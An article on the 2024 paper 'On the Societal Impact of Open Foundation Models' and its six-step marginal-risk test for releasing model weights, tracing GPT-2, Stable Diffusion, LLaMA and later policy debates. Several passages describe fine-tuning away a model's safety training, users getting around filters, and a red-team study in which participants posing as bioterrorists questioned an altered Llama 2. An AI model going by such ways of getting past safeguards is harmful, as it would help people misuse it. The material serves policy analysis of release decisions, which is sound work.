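# "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" and the marginal-risk test for releasing AI model weights

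## The dispute over releasing model weights, from GPT-2 to the 2024 paper

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. Some developers publish these models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Researchers and officials have argued since 2019 over whether publication makes misuse too easy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond a stated baseline, such as web search or the models that companies already sell access to. The paper sets out a six-step test for assessing this added risk, which can be large despite the word "marginal".

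### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output for a given input (Federal Register 2023). A large model has billions of weights. Training Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million at early-2024 cloud rates, but downloading the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behavior.

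A developer cannot take back model weights once people have downloaded them. It can delete the file from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can share them through peer-to-peer networks. A license can forbid harmful uses, but people who intend harm can ignore it. A company that keeps its weights private can at least try to cut off a customer who abuses the model.

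Kapoor and colleagues distinguish open models from closed ones mainly by this loss of control. They call a foundation model "open" (others say "open-weight") if its weights are widely available, and "closed" if not. The developer of an open model need not publish the training data or code, and may bar some users (by age, for instance) or forbid some uses. This definition is looser than the usual one for open-source software, which rules out restrictions on users or uses. Llama 2 counts as open even though Meta's license restricts its use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

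The authors call this division reductive but useful. It leaves out the intermediate levels of access described in an earlier policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). Most of the ten researchers who wrote the brief also co-wrote the paper. The brief arranged models along a scale. Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, was at one end. Then came models that people could reach through a website, through a programming interface, or through an interface that also allowed fine-tuning. GPT-NeoX was at the other end, with weights, data and code that its makers at the research group EleutherAI published without use restrictions.

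"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Access is broader, because a developer who tries to limit downloads to certain people can hardly check who they are, although skill and computing costs still keep many out. Users can customize the model more deeply by fine-tuning it, compressing it to run on smaller machines, or removing parts of it. They can also run and adapt it locally, without sending any data to the developer. The developer cannot rescind access. It also cannot easily monitor or moderate use, because by default it sees none of it, whether the model runs on a laptop, on a rented server or with a specialized hosting company. Hosting companies know which models they run, so some monitoring is possible if they cooperate.

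The same properties produce the benefits and the dangers. Running a model locally lets a hospital work with patient records that it could not send to an outside firm, but it also prevents the developer from seeing when someone uses the model for forgery. Fine-tuning lets people improve a model in languages its developer neglected, but also lets them remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Kapoor and colleagues credit open-weight models with spreading innovation, helping science, allowing outside scrutiny, weakening market concentration and letting more people decide what a model may do. They attach conditions to most of these benefits. For example, tracing a model's biases to their origin requires the training data as well as the weights.

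Adversarial prompts also get past the safeguards on closed models, and customers who can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service can weaken its safeguards. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a matter of degree, and no one can say how much risk a release adds without measuring that gap.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI made the release of model weights a public controversy in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, and on familiar topics the result was reasonable about half the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, or automate spam and phishing, so it withheld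 the full model and published the smallest version.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes a "staged release" of GPT-2. The company released progressively larger versions over nine months, using what it learned from each to decide on the next. Meanwhile, it gave outside partners access to the bigger versions for research.

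| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Time in public before the final release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | nine months |
| May | 355 million | six months |
| August | 774 million | about three months |
| November | 1.5 billion | none |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, describes the plan as an attempt to buy time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adjust. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction to the plan among academics who work on language, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right but thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better.

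Part of the dispute was already about how the model compared with existing tools. One argument was that fake text needed no special treatment, because people had been faking photographs with Photoshop for years. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, answered that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that the public had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Both sides accepted that older tools mattered, but they disagreed about how much the new one added to them.

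### What did GPT-2 add?

OpenAI's February 2019 post described political actors who were already using automated tools, fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online. The marginal risk of GPT-2 for disinformation is how much it would have helped such operations produce more text, lower the cost of producing it, or make it more believable. Solaiman and colleagues suggested a similar test, which would compare the time and expertise a person needs to produce a given amount of text, at a given quality, with and without the model. They left that comparison to future research.

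OpenAI's partners studied whether people found GPT-2's writing credible and whether the model could produce extremist propaganda. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news stories and asked whether they were credible. In results that OpenAI reported in August 2019, 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's stories credible, after a person had picked out the better samples, against 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. This is a striking result for a model of that age, but the study did not compare GPT-2 on cost or output with a hired writer, the propagandist's alternative. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for each. Extremists could already write their own propaganda, though, and the experiment did not measure how much more of it would reach anyone.

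Bommasani and colleagues later argued that the bottleneck in influence operations is spreading disinformation, since generating it is comparatively easy, and that the platforms that control distribution are a better target for policy. If they are right, cheaper text helps a campaign much less than the fall in cost suggests. An exception would be an operation that lacked writers, for example in a foreign language.

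One of OpenAI's decisions, to release the full GPT-2 model, rested on a marginal comparison. In a later Cornell survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. With the 774-million version already public, OpenAI judged the last increase to be low and said this made it more inclined to publish. That reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the baseline. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, released in August, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, released in May. A developer that always compares a new model with its own previous release can find each increase small even when the total increase is large.

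Other people's work also changed the baseline, because withholding the weights prevented less as GPT-2 became easier to replicate. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and a group from Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had foreseen replication in February, when it said that its approach would limit the number of early copies and give the field more time.

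### Nine months without visible misuse

The November 2019 report describes "minimal evidence of misuse", and OpenAI's announcement that month says there was "no strong evidence" of it. Both statements are based mainly on monitoring public forums, including sites with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. OpenAI's staff saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly just after the publicity in February, by people who showed little technical understanding. Talk of using it for spam and phishing continued, but the staff found no one writing code to do so.

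Solaiman and colleagues sort malicious actors into three tiers: unskilled people, people who can build a tool such as a spambot, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. The lower two tiers tend to talk in public, so if GPT-2 had given them an easy and attractive weapon, some sign of it would probably have turned up. The lack of any sign is decent evidence about those two tiers, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that they posed a less immediate threat than it had feared.

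The lack of observed misuse shows very little about the top tier. According to the report, such groups are hard to observe, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. No one could have reliably recognized GPT-2's text in circulation, either. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 percent of the time. If one post in a thousand were synthetic and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, it would flag about 50 genuine posts for every fake one it caught. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

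The public did not have the full model during those nine months. The record covers nine months of the smallest version and about three of the 774-million-parameter one, so it cannot show that publishing all four versions in February would have been harmless, or that staging the release prevented harm. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful for propaganda, but there was no all-at-once release of GPT-2 to compare with. Even a complete list of misuses would not measure marginal risk, because a spammer who replaces a template with GPT-2 and fools no more people has misused the model without adding to the harm.

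Kapoor and colleagues discuss GPT-2 in one paragraph of a historical appendix, which covers none of this, and they do not apply their marginal-risk test to the model. They write that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the staged release and that the episode drew attention to the connection between release and misuse.

### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Misuse was plain in the next prominent case, Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. The model turns written descriptions into images and was one of the first of its kind widely available outside research. Stability AI also planned a staged release, offering the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Users easily got around the filters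 against sexual images. Pornography from modified versions spread quickly, and some of it was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here means sexual images of real people made or altered with software.

Meta tried a different limit in March 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. Researchers could download the weights after filling in a form and accepting a non-commercial license. The weights soon leaked as well, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released them. A staged or restricted release works only while everyone who has the weights keeps them private. OpenAI kept the largest version of GPT-2 from leaking for nine months, but far fewer people wanted that model.

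### From the executive order to the paper

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, said that publishing model weights widely could do a great deal for innovation, but that it could also seriously endanger security, for instance by letting people strip out a model's safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back, working through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. President Trump has since revoked the order, as his own 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, notes, but the consultation brought the marginal-risk argument before government officials.

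The policy brief that Bommasani and colleagues published in December 2023 already contained the core of the 2024 paper's argument, that the critical question is how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or to existing technology such as search engines, and that evidence on this was quite limited. The brief made an exception for non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children, where the harm was better documented. Even there, Bommasani and colleagues objected to the popular remedy of requiring licenses for models that take enormous computing power to train, because the image generators responsible take far less.

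NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), followed on February 21. Among other things, the agency asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. These are nearly the two baselines in the brief. NTIA cites the brief on other points (transparency and the scale from closed to open), so the similarity does not prove that the agency took the question from it.

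The full paper is dated six days later. The International Conference on Machine Learning published it that July as *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and selected it for an oral presentation. Its 25 authors came from 16 organizations, according to Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the project's page. Many were academics at Princeton, Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere, and some came from civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Others worked at Meta, which publishes the Llama models; at Hugging Face and GitHub, which host models and code; and at Mozilla AI, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative. None were from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The paper states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers'.

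Those affiliations matter to one part of the argument, who bears the burden of proof, though they do not refute anything in the paper. In its March 2024 reply to NTIA, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) held that outside NCII and child sexual abuse material, substantive requirements on developers should rest on substantial empirical evidence. While evidence is scarce, that rule favors release and benefits organizations that publish or host weights. Kapoor and colleagues recognized the general problem and asked governments to fund research on these risks and keep it suitably independent of the developers' interests.

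## The six-step test and what it found in earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues say open weights let more people decide what a model may do, and they attach caveats to every other benefit they claim. Open models support innovation, although their developers rarely see the user feedback that closed developers learn from. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which they can't do after a company retires a closed one. Outsiders can examine the weights for dangerous behavior, but they can't learn about labor practices or energy use from them. A variety of customized models makes it less likely that many products will fail in the same way at once. More companies can compete to build those products, though the markets for chips and computing power stay as concentrated as before. The evidence for openness is also incomplete, since Kapoor and colleagues call the size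 of the economic benefits "largely undocumented".

### The six steps

The test adapts threat modeling, a practice in computer security in which engineers work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what defenses already exist. An analyst applies the test to one misuse vector at a time, a specific way of using a model to do deliberate harm. One example is spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to its recipient.

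In the threat identification step, the analyst specifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is and what resources they have, since a lone fraudster and a state agency would work differently. For existing risk, the analyst establishes how much harm tailored emails already do without open models. For existing defenses, the analyst examines current protections, such as spam filters, email warnings and the law, and how well they work.

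The central step of the test is evidence of marginal risk, where the analyst shows what open models add, given existing risks and defenses. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little risk. A model that writes phishing emails also adds little if existing filters catch them as reliably as they catch emails written by people. A model adds more risk if it lets people do something new, such as making sexual images of a particular person, or if it produces so much material that the police cannot keep up.

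The analyst then considers how easy it would be to defend against new risks, because defenders will respond, sometimes using the same models. For example, researchers have used language models to build better disinformation detectors. Under "uncertainty and assumptions," the analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how fast models will improve or how much they will cost to run.

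The steps amount to estimating the harm with the weights public, after defenders have adapted, and subtracting the harm under the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues don't write this as a formula or require the analyst to produce a number.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" allows several baselines: existing technology, closed models and "other relevant reference points", including hypothetical ones. An open language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus may add almost no risk compared with a web search that finds the same facts, but a good deal compared with a closed model that refuses to answer. If users can trick the closed model into answering, that difference shrinks. The authors want analysts to examine the safeguards on closed models rather than assume that keeping the weights private makes a model safe. Two analysts who agree on every fact can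 therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same release if they choose different baselines.

### Seven studies, one for each kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to one earlier study for each of seven misuse vectors they found in the literature on open models. Each study had to analyze the misuse and discuss openness in some way, but it did not have to compare open models with anything else.

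*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applies the test to one study for each of seven risks. Three of the studies are *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) on cyberattacks, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) on pandemic agents, and *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) on child sexual abuse material. The others are by Hazell (2023) on spear phishing, Musser (2023) on disinformation, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on scams with cloned voices, and Lakatos (2023) on non-consensual intimate imagery. An appendix to the February 2024 version explains whether each study addressed each step fully, partly or not at all.

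| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defenses | Marginal risk | Ease of defense | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | full | part | none | none | part | none |
| Cyberattacks | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Pandemic agents | full | none | part | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | part | part | part | part | full |
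| NCII | full | part | none | part | part | none |
| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Together they earned full marks on only seven of their 36 scores, and five of those were for naming the threat. Four of the studies presented no evidence of marginal risk.

Most of the gaps concern what happens after someone uses the model. Hazell described how unskilled scammers could use a language model to write personalized emails, but did not analyze whether those emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not analyze the cost of distributing it, including running fake accounts and evading moderators. Lakatos found tens of millions of visitors to sites offering sexual images of this kind and attributed the growth to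 open models, but did not compare those models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

### Pandemic agents and child sexual abuse material

Gopal and colleagues ran an experiment with 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed as bioterrorists, openly stated their malicious intent, and tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They questioned two versions of Llama 2. Meta's chat version almost always refused overtly malicious requests, while a version that outside developers had fine-tuned for about $200 to ignore its safety training nearly always answered them. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information they needed, though one participant came very close.

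The study defines its threat clearly, but all the participants could search the web as they worked, and no group used the web alone. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the altered model added to a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that they were claiming a model helps non-experts understand the information and judge quickly whether a plan is feasible, not that the information is unavailable elsewhere. That is plausible, and they could have tested it by including a group with only web access.

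Gopal and colleagues were mainly concerned about future models, and they conceded that current ones had arguably not become too dangerous to release. In their experiment, Meta's version, with its refusals, stood in for a future closed model with near-perfect safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues permit hypothetical baselines of this kind, so a score of "part" for marginal risk would have been defensible. But they gave no credit, partly because Gopal and colleagues had no evidence on how well closed models resist users who trick or fine-tune them. The safeguards in the experiment were certainly weak, since Gopal and colleagues report that Meta's version would give the same information to someone who worked hard enough to get around its refusals.

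Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff wrote their report for the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children. Their report is the only one of the seven studies that met every step. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it starts with a measured baseline, which is that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums examined. It then covers existing defenses, including the law and the lists of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognize known images.

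Thiel and colleagues identified several ways open models add to the harm. Offenders can train a model on pictures of a child who has already suffered abuse and make new ones. People caught with real images can claim that a computer generated them. Moderators and police have to search through growing numbers of realistic fakes to find the children who need help. Thiel and colleagues also connected these harms to open weights, since most of the generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and users had disabled the watermarks meant to identify its output. They assessed possible defenses and their shortcomings, and noted that the legal status of generated images was uncertain.

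A study can meet every step while the harm is still small. In mid-2023, AI-generated material was a tiny share of the total, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's report based its case on how the harm arises and where it was heading. In *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, the Observatory said that the misuse was growing and would probably get worse without broad intervention. Kapoor and colleagues accepted this combination of a clear mechanism and evidence about which models offenders used, so a study can pass the test without a controlled experiment.

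### What seven studies can support

Kapoor and colleagues state several times that a study can be incomplete without being flawed. By incomplete, they mean that the study does not, on its own, show that open models have increased the risk to society. An incomplete study also does not show that the risk is small. Some of the seven studies also had other aims. Seger and colleagues wrote about release decisions in general and recommended assessments that cover how easily users could remove a model's safeguards, but Kapoor and colleagues scored only their discussion of cyberattacks.

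One study per misuse vector is enough to show that researchers could publish a serious warning about open models without measuring what those models added, but not to show what the whole literature on phishing or biological weapons contains. Several partial studies might complete the test together, if one measured existing harm and another tested the defenses. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" does not explain why each study was chosen over others on the same misuse, or give a rule for telling a full score from a partial one.

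In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues cite two biology experiments from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, that did compare access to language models with access to the internet. Neither found that the models significantly increased access to the information needed for an attack. If the table had used either as its biology study, it would probably show some evidence on marginal risk, and that evidence would suggest that the risk was low.

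The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that "current research is insufficient" to characterize the marginal risk across several misuse vectors. That may well have been true in 2024, but seven hand-picked studies cannot establish it. The review is more convincing as an explanation of why people disagreed. Some had read that a model provides virology information and others that the same information is online, so each group had seen only part of an analysis.

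### A low marginal risk: finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues also carried out two short analyses, which they call preliminary. One concerns automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The people who might misuse it range from individual hackers to state-sponsored groups.

Attackers had such tools long before language models. Fuzzers, for instance, feed a program many unexpected inputs until something breaks. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, pay outsiders who report them, and layer protections so that one failure does not expose the whole system.

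On marginal risk, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Criminals were advertising such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether the products relied on open models. A closed model might not be much safer. The company that runs it can monitor how customers use it, but an attacker's request to find a flaw looks the same as one from an engineer who wants to fix it. The authors gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently disclosed flaw, and both spotted that the code copied data without checking whether it would fit. One example is little evidence of how the two models compare on harder problems, but in this case the closed model gave the same help as the open one.

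Kapoor and colleagues also expected defenders to benefit from the technology. Researchers had used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" states three assumptions behind that conclusion: defenders keep better access to the best tools, they invest in using them, and better models do not greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. These assumptions matter more to the conclusion than the lack of known misuse, since a capable attacker has every reason to hide its methods. The conclusion is also narrow and does not cover, for example, writing malware, which the paper says needs a separate analysis. Later evidence is needed to judge whether the assumptions have held.

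### A considerable marginal risk: sexual images of real people

The other analysis concerns digitally altered NCII. Individuals or online groups typically make these images, and their targets include people they know and public figures.

This harm is also older than foundation models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and later face-swapping programs. A single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with such methods. Existing defenses were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. The most useful defenses targeted distribution. The nonprofit Stop NCII, for example, coordinated the removal of known images across platforms.

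Open image models made the problem worse because someone can fine-tune one to produce sexual images of a particular person, and people with no photo-editing skill can use that version once it is available. Companies that run closed image generators can block such requests, but users of open models easily get around similar restrictions. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" cites several real incidents that clearly harmed victims. It rates the marginal risk as considerable against both baselines, older tools and closed models, but gives no count of the images that open models had produced.

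Many of these models can run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the authors thought it was generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. They thought authorities and platforms could still act against versions built specifically for this purpose and the images themselves. They were less sure about new laws, because people can share images anonymously or through encrypted channels.

Even perfect safeguards on future models would leave the existing ones in use, which makes the result hard to apply to a new release. Open image models as a group had added a great deal of harm, but one more model of similar quality might add little, because people who want to make such images already have the tools. The new model's marginal risk depends on whether the analyst compares it with a world that has no open image models or with the world as it is.

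### What the test leaves out, and what the authors recommend

Kapoor and colleagues do not present the test as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, or count what society loses if a developer keeps the weights private. An analyst who finds a considerable risk still has to decide whether it is worth taking. The test also covers only known kinds of misuse, not "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody has thought of yet.

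The test can also show where people need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so. For example, reducing NCII requires model developers to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over, which the authors call speculative. That exclusion matters to readers whose main fear is loss of control over AI, because even a low score for every misuse in the table would not measure that risk.

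To address the gaps it found, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends that developers of open models say which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to the companies that build on their models, so that no measure is missed. It also recommends that researchers describe the situation before a release, use realistic threats, and study the whole chain from the model to the harm, including the platforms and services in between.

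"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends that governments fund research first. They would intervene further, for example by strengthening the targets of attack, only if the research reduces the uncertainty and shows a significant marginal risk. The paper also recommends that governments check how new rules would affect open developers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most proposals do not mention open models but may still affect them differently from closed ones. A law that held developers responsible for everything people do with a model would be hard for open developers to obey, because they cannot see or stop what users do.

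"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also asks competition regulators to measure the benefits of openness. If people choose a model mainly for its quality, open weights may do less for competition and prices than their supporters expect.

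## Adoption by governments and developers, and the objections

Within a year of the paper's publication, a US agency and an international panel of experts had taken up marginal risk as a way to judge open weights. A Chinese developer has since co-written a framework that uses it. The three chose different baselines, and much of the criticism of marginal risk concerns the choice of baseline.

### NTIA's three baselines

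NTIA received 332 comments on its February 2024 request, and the commenters generally agreed that it should analyze marginal risks and benefits. In its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the executive order's definition. It must also come from future open models, in addition to the risk from those that people can already download. NTIA considers this last condition most relevant to policies that restrict releases.

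Since a risk has to meet all three conditions, the comparison that shows the smallest difference decides the result. A new open model could be far more dangerous than a search engine and still add no marginal risk in NTIA's sense, if an equally capable open model came out a month earlier. Kapoor and colleagues let analysts use existing open models as the baseline but do not require it. NTIA saw that developers might abuse this comparison, and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

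NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, for example by tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. That lag matters because a closed model can give early warning of what people will be able to download months or years later. NTIA also acknowledged that waiting has a serious weakness, because the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model was public.

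### From "consensus" to "complex in practice"

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as lead author, recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be evaluated in terms of marginal risk. It justified this on grounds of proportionality, since a rule should not burden open models for dangers that exist without them. The 2026 edition endorses the test less strongly, presenting marginal risk as "one approach" and calling it "complex in practice".

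*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.AI, is the most detailed use of the marginal-risk test by a developer. It cites Kapoor and colleagues for the principle that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. It sets the depth of testing by comparing the release with the best closed models. A release that exceeds those models calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them calls for standardized tests and shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and community.

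This scale measures how a model compares with its competitors rather than how dangerous it is, so an open model with unchanged abilities can drop into a lighter category when a closed company releases something stronger. Tse and colleagues guard against this with fixed "red lines" for outcomes such as biological and cyber attacks, and a developer whose model crosses one is supposed to suspend the release. They also want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, and they want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after fine-tuning.

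A framework that Z.AI co-wrote uses the company's own GLM-5.3 as its example of a cautious release. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access and added an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI staged access to a single model, whereas OpenAI had staged GPT-2 mainly by model size. The framework's account does not include what the partners found or whether any finding could have stopped the release.

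### What "marginal" means, and what a closed service can see

Some readers of the 2024 paper took "marginal" to mean "minor" and objected that victims of AI-assisted fraud would not consider the risk minor. Kapoor replied that the word refers to a comparison with closed models and other technology, that the risk itself may be high, and that someone should assess it before harm occurs.

Phishing produced a more substantial disagreement. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argued that no company can stop even a closed model from writing phishing emails, because the text looks like ordinary marketing and the harmful part, the link or attachment, is never given to the model. Critics answered that the company also has the customer's login details and full history of requests, and can compare them with those of other customers. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a closed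 service might catch the scammer, not how often it does. It also means that the proper baseline is the whole closed service, including its monitoring, not just the model's refusals.

### Small increases that add up

The 2026 edition of the safety report warns that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a large one. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 5 percent over its previous level, the risk ends up about 63 percent higher than at the start. An analyst who compares each model only with its predecessor will report a 5 percent increase every time. The releases could come from one company over several years or from ten companies in a month. A company could also comply with a limit on each release's marginal risk by releasing smaller improvements more often.

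The six-step test doesn't require the analyst to move the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow a fixed one, such as the technology of 2023, and the tenth release would show the full 63 percent against it. The objection therefore applies to people who reset the baseline each time, as OpenAI did when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version it had published three months earlier. NTIA's third condition has the same effect.

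Resetting the baseline is sometimes right. If two equally capable open models appear on consecutive days, the second adds little risk, and withholding it would prevent little harm. The problem arises when nobody tracks the total risk added by successive releases.

A fixed baseline shows how far risk has risen but not how much risk is tolerable, and Kapoor and colleagues do not propose a limit. The *International AI Safety Report* calls for companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk. Without one, it warns, they may approve an unacceptably dangerous technology through a series of small steps, a "boiling frog" scenario.

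The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers hesitate to adopt a fixed standard because it could hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also says the alternative, a marginal-risk test, may allow "risk creep", and it regards the choice between them as an open question. A government could reduce the careful company's disadvantage by applying the fixed standard to everyone, at least within its borders.

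### Other developers' recklessness as an excuse

One moral objection to the marginal-risk test is that other people's carelessness does not excuse one's own. If a laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding an equally careless laboratory across town does not make its work acceptable. Critics add that the test discourages cooperation, since each company can excuse itself by pointing to the others, even though all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

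The arithmetic can mislead, as in a hypothetical race between companies that each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed has a 10 percent chance of having made its system safe, and a safe system prevents any later disaster. The chance of catastrophe is then 90 percent of the chance that at least one company succeeds.

| Companies in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company to join |
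|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Dividing the total equally would assign each of the three companies about 30 points. That greatly overstates what the third company adds, because the catastrophe is already likely without it. The third company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is under 3 points. If all three are already racing, each can say the same about staying in the race, even though an agreement among them to stop would remove 89 points.

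The example concerns loss of control over AI, which Kapoor and colleagues exclude from their paper, and it involves building a system rather than publishing its weights. But the same pattern can occur with misuse. If scammers can choose among three equally good open models, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, while removing all three might change a lot. The baseline should therefore match the decision. A company that controls one release may need to know what happens if it alone holds back. A government writing a rule for every developer should compare the world under the rule with the world without it, and the last company's 3 points don't measure that difference.

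GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from an AI governance research center, argues that even a single company may wrongly conclude that it can safely relax its precautions because a rival has done so. Accidents such as bad medical advice tend to increase with the number of users, so a second careless product can add more harm. One company relaxing its precautions could also prompt many others to lower their standards at the same time.

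### Capabilities too dangerous to publish

A model can have zero marginal risk and still be too dangerous for anyone to have. If a closed model and an open one would help a terrorist equally, publishing the open model's weights adds no risk relative to the closed model, though both are unacceptable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) allows for this case. It says that some models might enable serious misuse if developers publish the weights, and that others might pose major risks however developers deploy them.

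Some developers have set limits that depend on more than whether a model is open. According to the summary of company policies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's framework for cyber and biological risks has three levels. Meta may release a model at the moderate level with suitable precautions, does not release one at the high level, and stops development at the critical level.

In July 2026, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, set off a debate in the United States about restricting open weights. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he does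 not support a ban, and his position is more conditional than his critics have suggested.

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supports withholding powerful chips from China and acting against companies that copy leading models on an industrial scale by training on their output. He also supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

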